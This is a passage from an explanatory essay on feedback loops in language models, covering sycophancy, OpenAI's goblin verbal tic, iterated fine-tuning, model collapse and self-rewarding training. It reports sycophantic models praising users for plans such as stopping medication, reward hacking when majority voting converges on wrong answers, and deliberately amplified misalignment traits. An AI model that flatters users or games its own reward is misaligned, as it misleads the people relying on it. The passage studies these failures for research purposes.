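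The comparison probably exaggerates the preference, because the other chatbot in the live experiment was told to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which few people would enjoy. A tactful assistant that explained the other person's side might have done much better, just as corrections with explanations did better than corrections without them in the reward-model tests by Sharma and colleagues.

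### Whether an assistant changes what people like

These experiments show that people prefer approval. A taste loop like the one in recommenders would also require that using a flattering assistant makes people like flattery more. Cheng and colleagues measured people's judgments after a single conversation and didn't test whether it changed what those people wanted from the next one.

The mix of users could change even if no one's taste did. Suppose half of an assistant's users like flattery and half prefer candour. If the assistant flatters everyone, and 90% of the first group but only 80% of the second return after each update, the first group will make up 64% of users after five updates. The remaining users' ratings would then favour flattery more strongly than the original users' did. People's intention to return was higher for the approving chatbot, which points toward such a shift.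 But Cheng and colleagues found no trait, such as personality or attitude to AI, that significantly altered the effect. If nearly everyone responds to approval in much the same way, the mix would shift less.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study a larger loop, in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users with an air of authority, and then learn them again. They suggest that this could eventually leave a population stuck on false beliefs. In their mathematical model, one assistant and $N-1$ users estimate an unknown number. Each user keeps taking noisy measurements. The assistant combines the users' beliefs, each weighted by $\lambda_1$, and each user then combines the assistant's belief, weighted by $\lambda_2$, with their own evidence. Users treat the assistant as an independent source even though its belief already includes theirs, so they count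 their own evidence again.

The group never arrives at the true value, with probability 1, if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1.$$

The left-hand side is the loop gain. One extra unit of confidence in the assistant adds $\lambda_2$ to the confidence of each of the $N-1$ users, and a share $\lambda_1$ of each increase is added back to the assistant's confidence. When the gain is above 1, this confidence grows by a constant factor each round, while new measurements add only a fixed amount, so early errors become permanent. When it is 1 or below, new measurements eventually outweigh the early errors. With 100 users, the gain exceeds 1 when both weights are just over 0.1.

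The result proves only that the group doesn't reach exactly the right answer, and the group could still end up close to it. The threshold gets easier to cross as the number of users grows, and a million users would need weights of only about 0.001. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people give each opinion less weight in a larger group, and that fact-checking and other independent sources counteract the feedback. The gain in the real world therefore depends on weights that nobody has measured.

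The paper also simulated 100 users who repeatedly consulted an authority about opinions taken from a debate forum on Reddit. On all four topics, the users converged on a position near one end of the scale. But the same small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played both the users and the authority, so its leanings may have influenced where they converged.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations on a site that gave access to OpenAI's models for a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Over time this variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. However, the trend turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, as the hypothesis predicts.

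A stricter test followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for differences between them. On all six measures of variety, more version changes were associated with less variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the researchers' preferred measure narrowly missed significance ($p = 0.07$). The measure also covers what people wrote about, which may change because they use the tool for different tasks, even if their beliefs stay the same. A new version can also differ from the old one in many ways unrelated to what it learned from users. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why variety dropped, and suggest that companies with their own chatbots could find out with longer randomised experiments.

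## Models trained on their own earlier outputs

Qiu and colleagues describe a loop in which a model's ideas pass through people before they return as training data. In a data loop, one model's outputs directly become training data for the next. This can happen by accident, when a developer collects web pages that an earlier model wrote, or on purpose, when a developer fine-tunes a new model on an old one's answers. Developers may use a reward to choose which outputs to keep, or keep everything.

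When a model learns from an earlier model's answers, a habit spreads only if something besides copying favours it, such as a reward, a filter or a bias in how models learn. Suppose 3% of a model's answers contain an odd phrase. If the next model learns from those answers and reproduces them faithfully, 3% of its answers will contain the phrase too, so the gain is 1. If half the training data is human writing that never uses the phrase, the share falls to 1.5%, a gain of 0.5.

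*On the Amplification of Linguistic Bias through Unintentional Self-reinforcement Learning* (2023) raised the concern that training models on their own earlier outputs could amplify their preferences for certain words, tones and styles. In 2026, OpenAI described a possible real case.

### OpenAI's goblins

*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the context needs. Some of OpenAI's models had a tic of mentioning goblins. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes an answer that called ovens "filthy little goblins".

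OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins back to at least GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases didn't look especially alarming at the time.

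GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase in goblin mentions, concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, an optional setting whose system prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI had trained this personality with a separate reward. To check that reward, the company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to give higher scores to the answers with those words. This figure is the share of datasets, not of individual comparisons. OpenAI doesn't say how much higher the scores were, but training can turn even a small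 advantage into a large change, as in the five-round calculation.

Mother Jones attributes the high scores to human evaluators. OpenAI's post doesn't say who or what did the scoring.

The reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but the tic also appeared in answers written without that prompt. OpenAI tracked mentions of creatures during training, with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. If creature words became five times as common in Nerdy answers, for example, they also became about five times as common in ordinary ones, though from a much lower starting point. Both kinds of answer come from the same network, so training that changes one can easily change the other.

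### Which steps of the loop OpenAI measured

OpenAI then describes a five-step feedback loop, but its evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

| Step | Evidence in OpenAI's post |
|---|---|
| 1. Training rewards a playful style | The company designed the reward to do this |
| 2. Some of the rewarded answers contain the tic | Measured in the audit of the reward |
| 3. The model uses the tic more often during training | Measured with and without the Nerdy prompt |
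| 4. Developers reuse the model's answers for supervised fine-tuning | A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found "many" examples with creature words |
| 5. The model becomes more likely to produce the tic | Inferred |

The first three steps are a one-time case of a misspecified proxy with an unexpectedly wide side effect, and only the last two complete the feedback loop. For step 4, OpenAI doesn't say how many examples it found, how many of them a model had written, or how common such words are in ordinary text. Some examples would have been harmless, since most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate, though raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the tic.

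OpenAI could have tested step 5 by training two copies of a model on the same fine-tuning data, with the creature words removed from one copy's data. It reports no such comparison in its post, and says only that later training "can" spread or reinforce a rewarded tic, especially when developers reuse the outputs. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* states as fact that a feedback loop spread the habit to other modes. The spread OpenAI measured happened during reinforcement learning and doesn't require anyone to reuse the answers.

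The best evidence for the loop is GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality but whose outputs mentioned goblins and gremlins even more often than GPT-5.4's. However, its training started before OpenAI found the cause, so it probably included the faulty reward, which alone could explain the increase.

Even if reused answers did contribute, the gain could have been well below 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward adds one unit of excess goblins to each model and that reused answers carry over 40% of the previous model's excess (a gain of 0.4). The excess would grow from 1 in the first model to 1.4 in the second and 1.56 in the third. If OpenAI then removed the reward, it would shrink to 0.62 in the next model and 0.25 in the one after. With a gain above 1, it would keep growing even without the reward.

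OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. This was sensible, but the filter also cuts the feedback loop, so researchers can't use later models to measure how strongly the loop had amplified those words. For GPT-5.5, the company relied on an instruction in Codex. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the instruction, which bans mentions of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's question.

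Outsiders can't easily check whether other models have similar habits. Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements for the newest releases. They also review research on words that models overuse in scientific abstracts. Preference training is a plausible cause of this overuse, but the mechanism is unsettled.

### Seven traits, copied from model to model

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a trait grows when models learn from their predecessors. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further, as with rounding a number.

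The researchers fine-tuned small and medium-sized open models on a few examples to give each one of seven traits. The traits were sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, a mystical "bliss", superstitious optimism ("lucky"), pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and misalignment, in this case giving reckless financial advice. Each model then wrote the training data for the next. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to 12 test questions from 1 to 100 for how strongly they showed the trait. A run counted as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the score was at least 15 points higher than the score of the first model with the trait.

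The team used three kinds of training. The first was supervised fine-tuning on answers to personal questions, and the second was fine-tuning on free-form documents, which imitated pretraining on web text at a small scale. In both, each cycle normally started again from the original model, so the trait could pass from one cycle to the next only through the data. The third was DPO, with preferred answers from the latest model and rejected ones from the original.

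| Training method | Each cycle starts from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers | Original model | Traits mostly persisted or faded, with isolated cases of amplification |
| Fine-tuning on answers | Latest model | Much the same (reported for hopelessness) |
| Fine-tuning on documents | Original model | Amplification in 12 of 270 runs |
| Fine-tuning on documents | Latest model | No significant amplification |
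| DPO | Original model | Mostly no amplification |
| DPO | Latest model | Amplification across a wide range of settings |

The isolated cases of amplification were fragile. The lucky trait grew with 24 starting examples and 30 or 40 new answers per cycle, but with 26 starting examples it had almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. When Roe and colleagues repeated several of the successful runs with new random seeds, amplification recurred in 43 of 170 runs that kept the same first model, but in only 1 of 170 runs that also retrained that model. More data made traits more stable, and some lasted for 20 cycles without growing.

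When fine-tuning did amplify a trait, it usually damaged the model's writing. One model replied almost entirely in emojis, which a developer would surely notice. Sycophancy was harder to spot, because the models still wrote fluently while praising users for plans such as stopping their medication.

DPO was more worrying because the models trained with it mostly stayed coherent as the trait grew, although their sentences became much shorter. Bliss rose strongly, misanthropy moderately, and misalignment hardly at all.

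These results make the reward a more likely cause of the goblin habit's growth than the reuse of answers. Fine-tuning a model on its own answers rarely strengthened a trait in the experiment, but it often preserved one. Reused answers could therefore have kept the habit going from one release to the next while the reward strengthened it.

### Why DPO amplified the traits

In every DPO run, the reference model was the model that the cycle started from. Runs that continued from the latest model therefore got a new reference each cycle, so their small shifts could add up as in the five-round calculation. Runs that restarted from the original model had to make the whole change again each time.

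Re-anchoring has little effect, however, if nothing pushes the model in a consistent direction. Fine-tuning on answers or documents only trains a model to imitate them, and continuing from the latest model instead of re-anchoring made little difference in that case. With DPO, every cycle pushed the model away from the original model's answers and towards its own latest ones.

This is a closed feedback loop as well as re-anchoring, because the preferred answers also changed every cycle. Researchers could separate the two effects by continuing from the latest model each cycle but reusing the first cycle's answer pairs. If the trait still grew, re-anchoring would be enough to explain the growth.

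Restarting may also have worked partly because each cycle was short, usually a single pass over at most 160 pairs. In theory, DPO can amplify a trait even when each cycle restarts from the original model. Suppose the latest model's odds of showing a trait are twice the original's, and the two models differ in no other way. With unlimited data and training, DPO raises that ratio to the power $1/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.4$, the value in the experiment that amplifies least, a restarted model would end up with $2^{2.5}$, or about 5.7, times the original odds. A model that continued from the latest one would reach 11.3 times. So restarting may not be safe for a developer who trains for much longer in each cycle. Among the restarted runs, Roe and colleagues saw a trait grow only in those that combined a large dataset with a learning rate that stayed high, and that growth stopped after the second cycle.

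The preference rule is also artificial because it assumes that people always prefer the latest model's answers to the original's, however extreme the trait becomes. Real users might tire of constant mysticism, as some ChatGPT users seem to have tired of flattery. The lucky trait still grew in another version, where the rejected answers came from the model two cycles back instead of the original. But the newer model's answers still won every comparison, so the rule largely determines the direction of the change.

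The experiments were also limited in scale. The main DPO experiments used a 4-billion-parameter model, and all the experiments used short conversations and models from only two families. The DPO runs also didn't include sycophancy, the trait that matters most for assistants trained on user ratings. Roe and colleagues consider it a natural candidate for amplification because users may consistently prefer agreeable answers, but they didn't test this.

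### Model collapse

Most research on data loops is about a general loss of quality rather than the growth of one trait. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a process in which models' outputs pollute their successors' training data. Later models first lose rare material, known as the tails of the distribution. Eventually their outputs vary little and bear little resemblance to the original data.

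Models trained on their own earlier outputs degrade mainly because every dataset is finite. If one sentence in a thousand uses an unusual construction and a model writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the construction. If the successor learns only from those sentences, the construction is then permanently lost. Imperfect training methods and models too simple to capture the data add further errors.

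In the simplest version of the theory, each model copies its data exactly, so a form's expected share never changes and the gain is 1. The share still drifts by chance until one form has taken over completely. A form that starts with a 5% share has a 5% chance of being the one that takes over. Chance could also produce a lasting imbalance in the policing urn with equal crime in both districts, but here the drift continues until all variety is lost.

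Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, and then trained successive versions on text that their predecessors had written. Over the generations, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between, so lower is better. When each generation also saw a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly. The test may exaggerate the problem because the researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so favours common phrasing from the start.

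Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, questioned the assumption that synthetic data replaces real data. On the web, new text usually joins the old text. They trained sequences of small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, errors on test stories increased with every generation. When the new stories were an addition to the old ones, errors stayed level or fell. (The "real" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.)

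They explain this with a simple linear model. Replacing the data adds the same amount of error in every generation, so after ten generations the error is ten times that of the first. If the data accumulates, generation $i$ adds only $1/i^2$ as much, because its mistakes make up a smaller share of a growing dataset. The total after ten generations is about 1.55 times the first generation's error, and it can never exceed

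$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{i^2}=\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx 1.64.$$

A larger dataset isn't enough by itself. If the data grows at the same rate but is entirely synthetic, generation $i$ adds $1/i$, and the total rises slowly without limit.

The result was weaker for images. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on photographs of faces, keeping the real photographs slowed the damage but didn't stop it. The later models still produced varied faces but no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses. The researchers also cite an experiment in which a different kind of image model, trained on much less data, deteriorated quickly even though the earlier data stayed in the training set.

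Keeping the original data therefore protects against errors that build up by chance, at least for text. It protects less against a reward like the Nerdy one, which would push each new model in the same direction no matter how much human writing its pretraining data included.

### When the learner has a bias of its own

A data loop can also amplify a bias without any reward, if the learners are biased. Researchers who study how languages evolve call it iterated learning when each learner picks up a language from the previous learner's output. In a standard mathematical result, a chain of learners who follow the rules of probability ends up reflecting their prior, the assumptions they started with, rather than the first learner's data.

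Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) applied this idea to language models in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*. They built on Ren and colleagues (2024), who proved, under certain assumptions, that repeated self-training steadily amplifies a model's prior biases. Guo's team ran the experiment for ten generations on the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral. Each generation wrote 50,000 passages, and the team trained a fresh copy of the original model on them to produce the next generation.

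One bias was towards regular grammar. In English, the share of regular verb forms in a test set rose from 0.62 to 0.87 over the ten generations. Rare irregular forms disappeared first, with "wringed" replacing "wrung" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived. The share also rose in German and Turkish. The English share rose by about 2 to 3 percentage points per generation throughout, which looks more like the effect of a constant bias in each generation than growth that feeds on itself.

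Guo and colleagues also measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. This score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth, whereas steady amplification would have moved it in one direction. Keeping only the 70% of passages that did best on tests of meaning held the score at 0.48, while keeping a random 70% made no real difference.

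The grammar result conflicts with Roe and colleagues' main finding. In their fine-tuning experiments, starting each cycle from the original model usually left traits unchanged or weaker. Guo and colleagues also restarted from the original model each time, but regular grammar kept spreading. Roe and colleagues cite another study in which GPT-2's political bias grew as it trained on political documents it had generated.

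The teams may disagree partly because they counted different things. English regularity had risen by only 13 percentage points after five generations, so it would not have passed a 15-point threshold until later. The two scales aren't really comparable, but a threshold meant to ignore noise can also miss slow growth. Guo's team also used far more data in each generation than Roe's, whose experiments used at most about a thousand examples.

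Iterated learning suggests another explanation. A model that keeps restarting from its original state should drift back towards its original habits. This would weaken the unusual traits that Roe and colleagues implanted, but strengthen the tendency that Guo and colleagues measured, which the original model probably already had. On this view, restarting protects only against traits that training has added.

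That explanation doesn't fit all of the evidence. When Roe and colleagues repeated their runs with the same first model, hopelessness was the easiest trait to amplify again, with 20 of 30 runs succeeding. Yet the original models had shown little sign of it, scoring only about 2 and 4.5 out of 100. Many of the amplified models repeated apologies or single words, which suggests that the training had made them break down rather than amplified an existing bias.

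## Models that reward themselves

When a model learns from earlier outputs, an outside reward, such as the one behind the goblins, can determine which habits spread. In self-rewarding training, the model also supplies its own reward. It can grade its answers against written criteria. It can answer each question several times and reward the most common answer, a method called majority voting. Or it can reward the answers it gave with the most confidence. All three methods avoid the cost of human ratings or worked solutions.

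A model that rewards itself forms about as tight a closed feedback loop as possible. A single network produces both the answers and the reward, so every training update also changes how answers are scored, whereas users' standards may shift over months.

### A model that grades its own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started with Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of grading, which they kept only if the grades ranked the answers as people had. The resulting model then went through rounds of four steps:

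1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each answer out of 5, adding points for qualities such as relevance, usefulness and clarity. It does this three times, and the average is the reward.
4. DPO trains the model to prefer the answer with the highest grade to the one with the lowest.

The researchers ran only two such rounds, on 3,964 and 6,942 pairs of answers.

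| | Before self-rewarding | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Agreement of its grades with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average length of its answers | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The third row shows that the model became a better judge without any new examples of grading. Yuan and colleagues call this "a kind of virtuous circle", though they expect it to level off. Most of the model's skill as a judge still came from people. Its agreement with human rankings was 65.1% before it trained on the grading examples. Those examples added 13.6 points, and the two rounds of self-rewarding added 3.

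The growing length of the answers is a reason for caution because graders tend to favour long answers, and another language model, GPT-4, graded the first two rows. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that their own blind comparisons on 50 prompts agreed in direction with GPT-4's. Claude 2 also provided an outside check on the loop by comparing successive versions within each round to help decide when to stop training.

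Later methods mostly try to make the model a more reliable judge. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes one in which the model also evaluates its own judgments. The paper's own method grades mathematical solutions step by step, because earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly in mathematics. CREAM gives more weight to rankings on which successive versions of the model agree. Consistency is easier to measure than accuracy, but successive versions can agree on a wrong ranking.

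### What changes when the judge changes

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how much harm the changing judge does. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized model from Meta, to answer safely, with GPT-5 as the reference judge. At the start, the model's verdicts on its own answers agreed with GPT-5's 84.8% of the time. Three rounds of self-rewarding raised GPT-5's score for the quality of its answers from 89.9% to 92.2%.

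The researchers then reversed some of the model's correct verdicts before training. When this lowered the initial agreement to about 81%, quality rose by only 0.3 points over three rounds. At 72.1% agreement, quality fell by 13.3 points.

They repeated the 72.1% case with a frozen judge, which did not change while the answering model trained. Both versions shared the same first round. Over the next two rounds, quality fell by a further 12.8 points with the changing judge and 0.1 points with the frozen one. The first round therefore accounts for only about half a point of the total fall. The bad verdicts did little harm at first, but the damage grew more than twentyfold once the judge had learned from them, which suggests a loop gain well above 1. This experiment comes closer to isolating a self-reinforcing loop than the other experiments on language models.

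The level of agreement at which training becomes harmful depends on the model and the task. Without any tampering, the same method lowered the smaller Llama-3.2-3B from 88.6% to 45.4% in three rounds but raised Qwen-2.5-7B from 86.6% to 90.1%. The two models' answers were about equally good at the start, so a developer could not have predicted the decline from answer quality alone. But the smaller Llama was a poor judge, agreeing with GPT-5 only 71.8% of the time.

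### Majority voting and its collapse

Mathematics problems usually have a short final answer, which makes voting easy. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that training on majority votes roughly doubled a model's performance on competition problems it had not trained on. On some training sets, the result was comparable to training on correct answers. With longer training, performance could collapse. The paper suggests stopping early and using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when, so this method also needs some outside information.

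*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives examples of the collapse in a small model trained on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sucrose solution, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about a spinning wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. All the samples agreed, so both answers earned the full reward.

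Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, found that as performance collapsed, the model's final answers rapidly became less varied, until it gave the same answer to whole batches of different questions. Their remedy still bases the reward on how common an answer is, but leaves the words of the final answer out of the update, so training changes only the reasoning. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.3% accuracy over nine tests, compared with 41.4% for majority voting stopped at its best point and 43.9% for training on correct answers.

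The collapse can be hard to see from other tests. According to *Co-rewarding* (2025), models that had collapsed under majority voting did about as well as before on code and general knowledge, probably because the collapse mainly affected the final answer. Rewarding confidence causes a different collapse, in which the model puts nearly all the probability on a small set of tokens.

Voting can also go wrong on a single question if the most common answer is wrong, because that answer earns the reward and becomes more common in the next vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply as questions get harder.

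### Three measures of a biased reward

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, measure this problem in three ways. Suppose the model answers a question $G$ times, where $r_i$ is the reward that answer $i$ receives and $r_i^*$ is the reward it should receive, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Reward noise is the average error:

$$\rho_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\lvert r_i - r_i^*\rvert.$$

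Coupling measures how closely the reward follows the model's own opinion. If $\tilde r_i$ is the reward that the model's own samples would have produced by themselves, then

$$\rho_{\text{selfbias}} = 1 - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\lvert r_i - \tilde r_i\rvert.$$

Skew measures whether the errors mostly over-reward wrong answers or under-reward right ones. It is the ratio of total under-reward to total over-reward, minus the ratio that would result if errors were equally likely for right and wrong answers. The second ratio is $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of right answers. A negative skew means too much over-reward.

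If six of eight samples share a wrong answer and two are right, majority voting gives the six a reward of 1 and the two a reward of 0. All eight rewards are wrong, so the noise is 1.0. A frequency-based reward instead equals the answer's share of the samples, which is 0.75 for the wrong answer and 0.25 for the right one. Each reward is off by 0.75, so the noise is 0.75.

The lower noise makes no difference in this example because Tan and colleagues train with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rescales each group's rewards to the same average and spread. After rescaling, both methods push the model equally hard towards the wrong answer. Frequency-based rewards can help when there are at least three different answers. If five samples share one wrong answer, two are right and one gives another wrong answer, majority voting gives the two right samples the same reward as the rarer mistake,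 whereas the frequency-based method gives them a higher one.

The coupling is 1 under both methods, the highest possible value, because the model's own samples alone determine the reward. The skew is 0 under both, even though six wrong answers get the reward, because it compares the errors with evenly spread ones, and here every sample has the same error. A skew can appear across several questions. For example, if all eight samples are right on a second question, majority voting makes no errors there. Ten of the 16 samples are now right, so evenly spread errors would produce 1.67 times as much under-reward as over-reward. The actual ratio is 2 to 6, or 0.33, which makes the skew about −1.33.

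### Errors on purpose

Tan and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 375,000 arithmetic problems, which they generated so that the model could not have seen the answers in pretraining. They started from correct rewards and introduced errors, varying the noise, skew and coupling separately.

As noise increased, learning slowed and final accuracy fell, until training collapsed. For the same amount of noise, over-reward did more harm than under-reward, because failing to reward a right answer only weakens the push towards it, while rewarding a wrong answer pushes the model towards the mistake. Strong coupling amplified updates towards both right and wrong answers, so it helped on questions where the majority was right and did damage where the majority was wrong.

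Another test used ordinary majority voting but corrected some of the rewards during training. Without corrections, the model's final accuracy was 57.6%. Correcting a random 10% of the over-rewards raised it to 66.6%, correcting half raised it to 83.1%, and correcting all of them raised it to 96.0%. Correcting every under-reward raised it to only 74.8%. This is probably because, once the over-rewards are corrected, a question with a wrong majority gives every sample a reward of 0, so the model learns nothing from it. If only the under-rewards are corrected, the wrong majority is still rewarded alongside the right answers. There may also have been more over-rewards than under-rewards, as in the example with eight samples, so the test with constant noise is better evidence that each over-reward does more harm.

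The same arithmetic problems show how a self-confirming loop affects a model. The table gives the share of the model's answers that were right and the share of problems it got right at least once in 16 attempts.

| Training | Average accuracy | Right at least once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 89.2% |
| Majority voting | 57.4% | 60.2% |
| Frequency-based reward | 56.9% | 62.6% |
| Ensemble of four models | 71.5% | 75.8% |
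| Verified answers | 93.2% | 95.5% |

Majority voting improved the average, but the model could no longer find the right answer on almost 30% of the problems. The two figures for majority voting are nearly equal, so the model must have given much the same answer on every attempt. By then more voting would have helped little, because voting can't select a right answer that the model never produces.

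### Letting other models vote

Tan and colleagues' remedy is to train an ensemble, normally two copies of the same model, and pool their votes. Suppose the second copy in the example gives the right answer seven times out of eight. Together the two copies then have nine right answers and seven wrong ones, so the right answer wins and the first copy no longer gets a reward for its mistake.

The reward blends the majority vote with the frequency-based reward, relying more on the vote when the ensemble is confident. Training uses only some of the samples, with fewer from the majority answer when confidence in it is low. The copies train on different questions, which keeps them from becoming too similar, and the researchers merge them into one model at the end.

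The main test trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 competition problems and measured its accuracy on six other sets. The ensemble method reached 37.5%, compared with 33.0% for ordinary majority voting, 35.3% for the best self-rewarding baseline and 38.9% for training on verified answers. The ensemble used the same total number of samples but about twice the memory.

An ensemble lowers the coupling, but it can't correct an error on which all its members agree. The copies start out identical, so they share many of their mistakes. In the main test, their joint vote was only about 4 percentage points more accurate than an average copy. On arithmetic, even four copies remained more than 20 points behind training on verified answers.

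### A guarantee that training settles

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, make a more optimistic case. They prove that repeated self-rewarding can overcome a poor start, because the initial model's influence shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. In their theory, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it:

$$r_t(x,y) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x).$$

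The latest model also becomes the reference for each new round, so this is re-anchoring as well as a closed loop. The proof makes three main assumptions:

- **Realizability:** the ideal policy for the training objective is one that the model can represent.
- **Minimum confidence:** for every prompt and in every round, the model gives its most likely answer at least some fixed probability $c$.
- **Margin:** the most likely answer always stays ahead of the runner-up by at least a fixed factor, whose logarithm is $\gamma$.

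With a suitably weak KL penalty, the chance that the final model gives its own most likely answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is then at most about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\,\delta}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{nc}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}}\,\right),$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here $n$ is the number of examples per round and $T$ the number of rounds. The quantity $\kappa_0$ describes the initial model. It is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the probability of the most likely answer, so a model that spreads its probability thinly has a high $\kappa_0$. The term that contains it shrinks with every round. Fu and colleagues also prove that a single round can fail when $\kappa_0$ is large, which is their argument for repeating the process.

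A "poor start" in this theorem therefore means an unsure model. The bound contains nothing about whether the most likely answer is correct.

### When both results can hold

The ideal update shows why the guarantee and the self-confirming loop are compatible. It multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales. Because the reward $r$ is the log of that probability, the multiplication raises the probability to the power $1+1/\beta$. If $\beta = 1$, each round squares the odds between any two answers.

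Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%. The wrong answer's share rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. The difference in reward between the two answers doubles each round, from 0.41 to 0.81 to 1.62. With the fixed reward that favoured agreement, this difference stayed the same and the odds grew by the same factor each round. The loop gain here is 2, measured on the logarithm of the odds, so the loop is self-reinforcing, and the theorem describes where it ends up. If the 60% answer had been the right one, the model would have been right 96% of the time after three rounds.

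*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves something similar for majority voting. Under the theorem's assumptions, training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, which results in reward hacking if that answer is wrong. Whether training helps therefore depends on how often the most likely answer is right. On the arithmetic problems it was apparently right a little over half the time, which would explain why majority voting raised accuracy from 41.5% to 57.4% but could not raise it much further.

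Fu and colleagues' theorem does not support their claim that it is a theoretical safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. The theorem treats the final model's favourite answer as the reference, so a model that answers 0 to every question with complete certainty would satisfy the bound perfectly. Its conditions on confidence and margin also apply to every round, so it assumes some of the stability that a developer would want it to prove.

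The theory describes rewards for confidence closely and majority voting reasonably well. It fits less well when a model grades answers against written criteria, as Yuan and colleagues' model did, because a model can sometimes recognise a mistake in an answer it was likely to give. This kind of grading could lead to real improvement, but only if the model judges well enough, which the theorem doesn't cover.

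Before training, a developer could use a few hundred problems with known answers to check how often the model's most common answer is right, or how often its grades agree with people's. Easy and hard problems need separate checks, because an average could hide the hard ones on which most votes go to the wrong answer.

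## Feedback loops at inference time, without training

Self-rewarding training updates a model's weights in every round, but a feedback loop can also form during inference, when a finished model is in use and its weights stay fixed. A language model's answer depends on its weights and on its context, the text it receives with each request. If a program runs the model repeatedly and adds each result to the context, the model's earlier actions affect its later ones.

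Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, write this cycle as

$$a_t = \mathrm{LLM}(u, \omega_t),$$

where $u$ is the user's instruction, $\omega_t$ is what the model observes at step $t$, and $a_t$ is the action it takes. The action changes the surroundings, which produce the next observation, $\omega_{t+1}$. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, notes that researchers often call such adaptation in-context reinforcement learning.

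The effect on the model normally ends with the context, because a new conversation starts without the history. But posted tweets, file deletions and code edits persist, and an agent can come across them again later.

### In-context reward hacking

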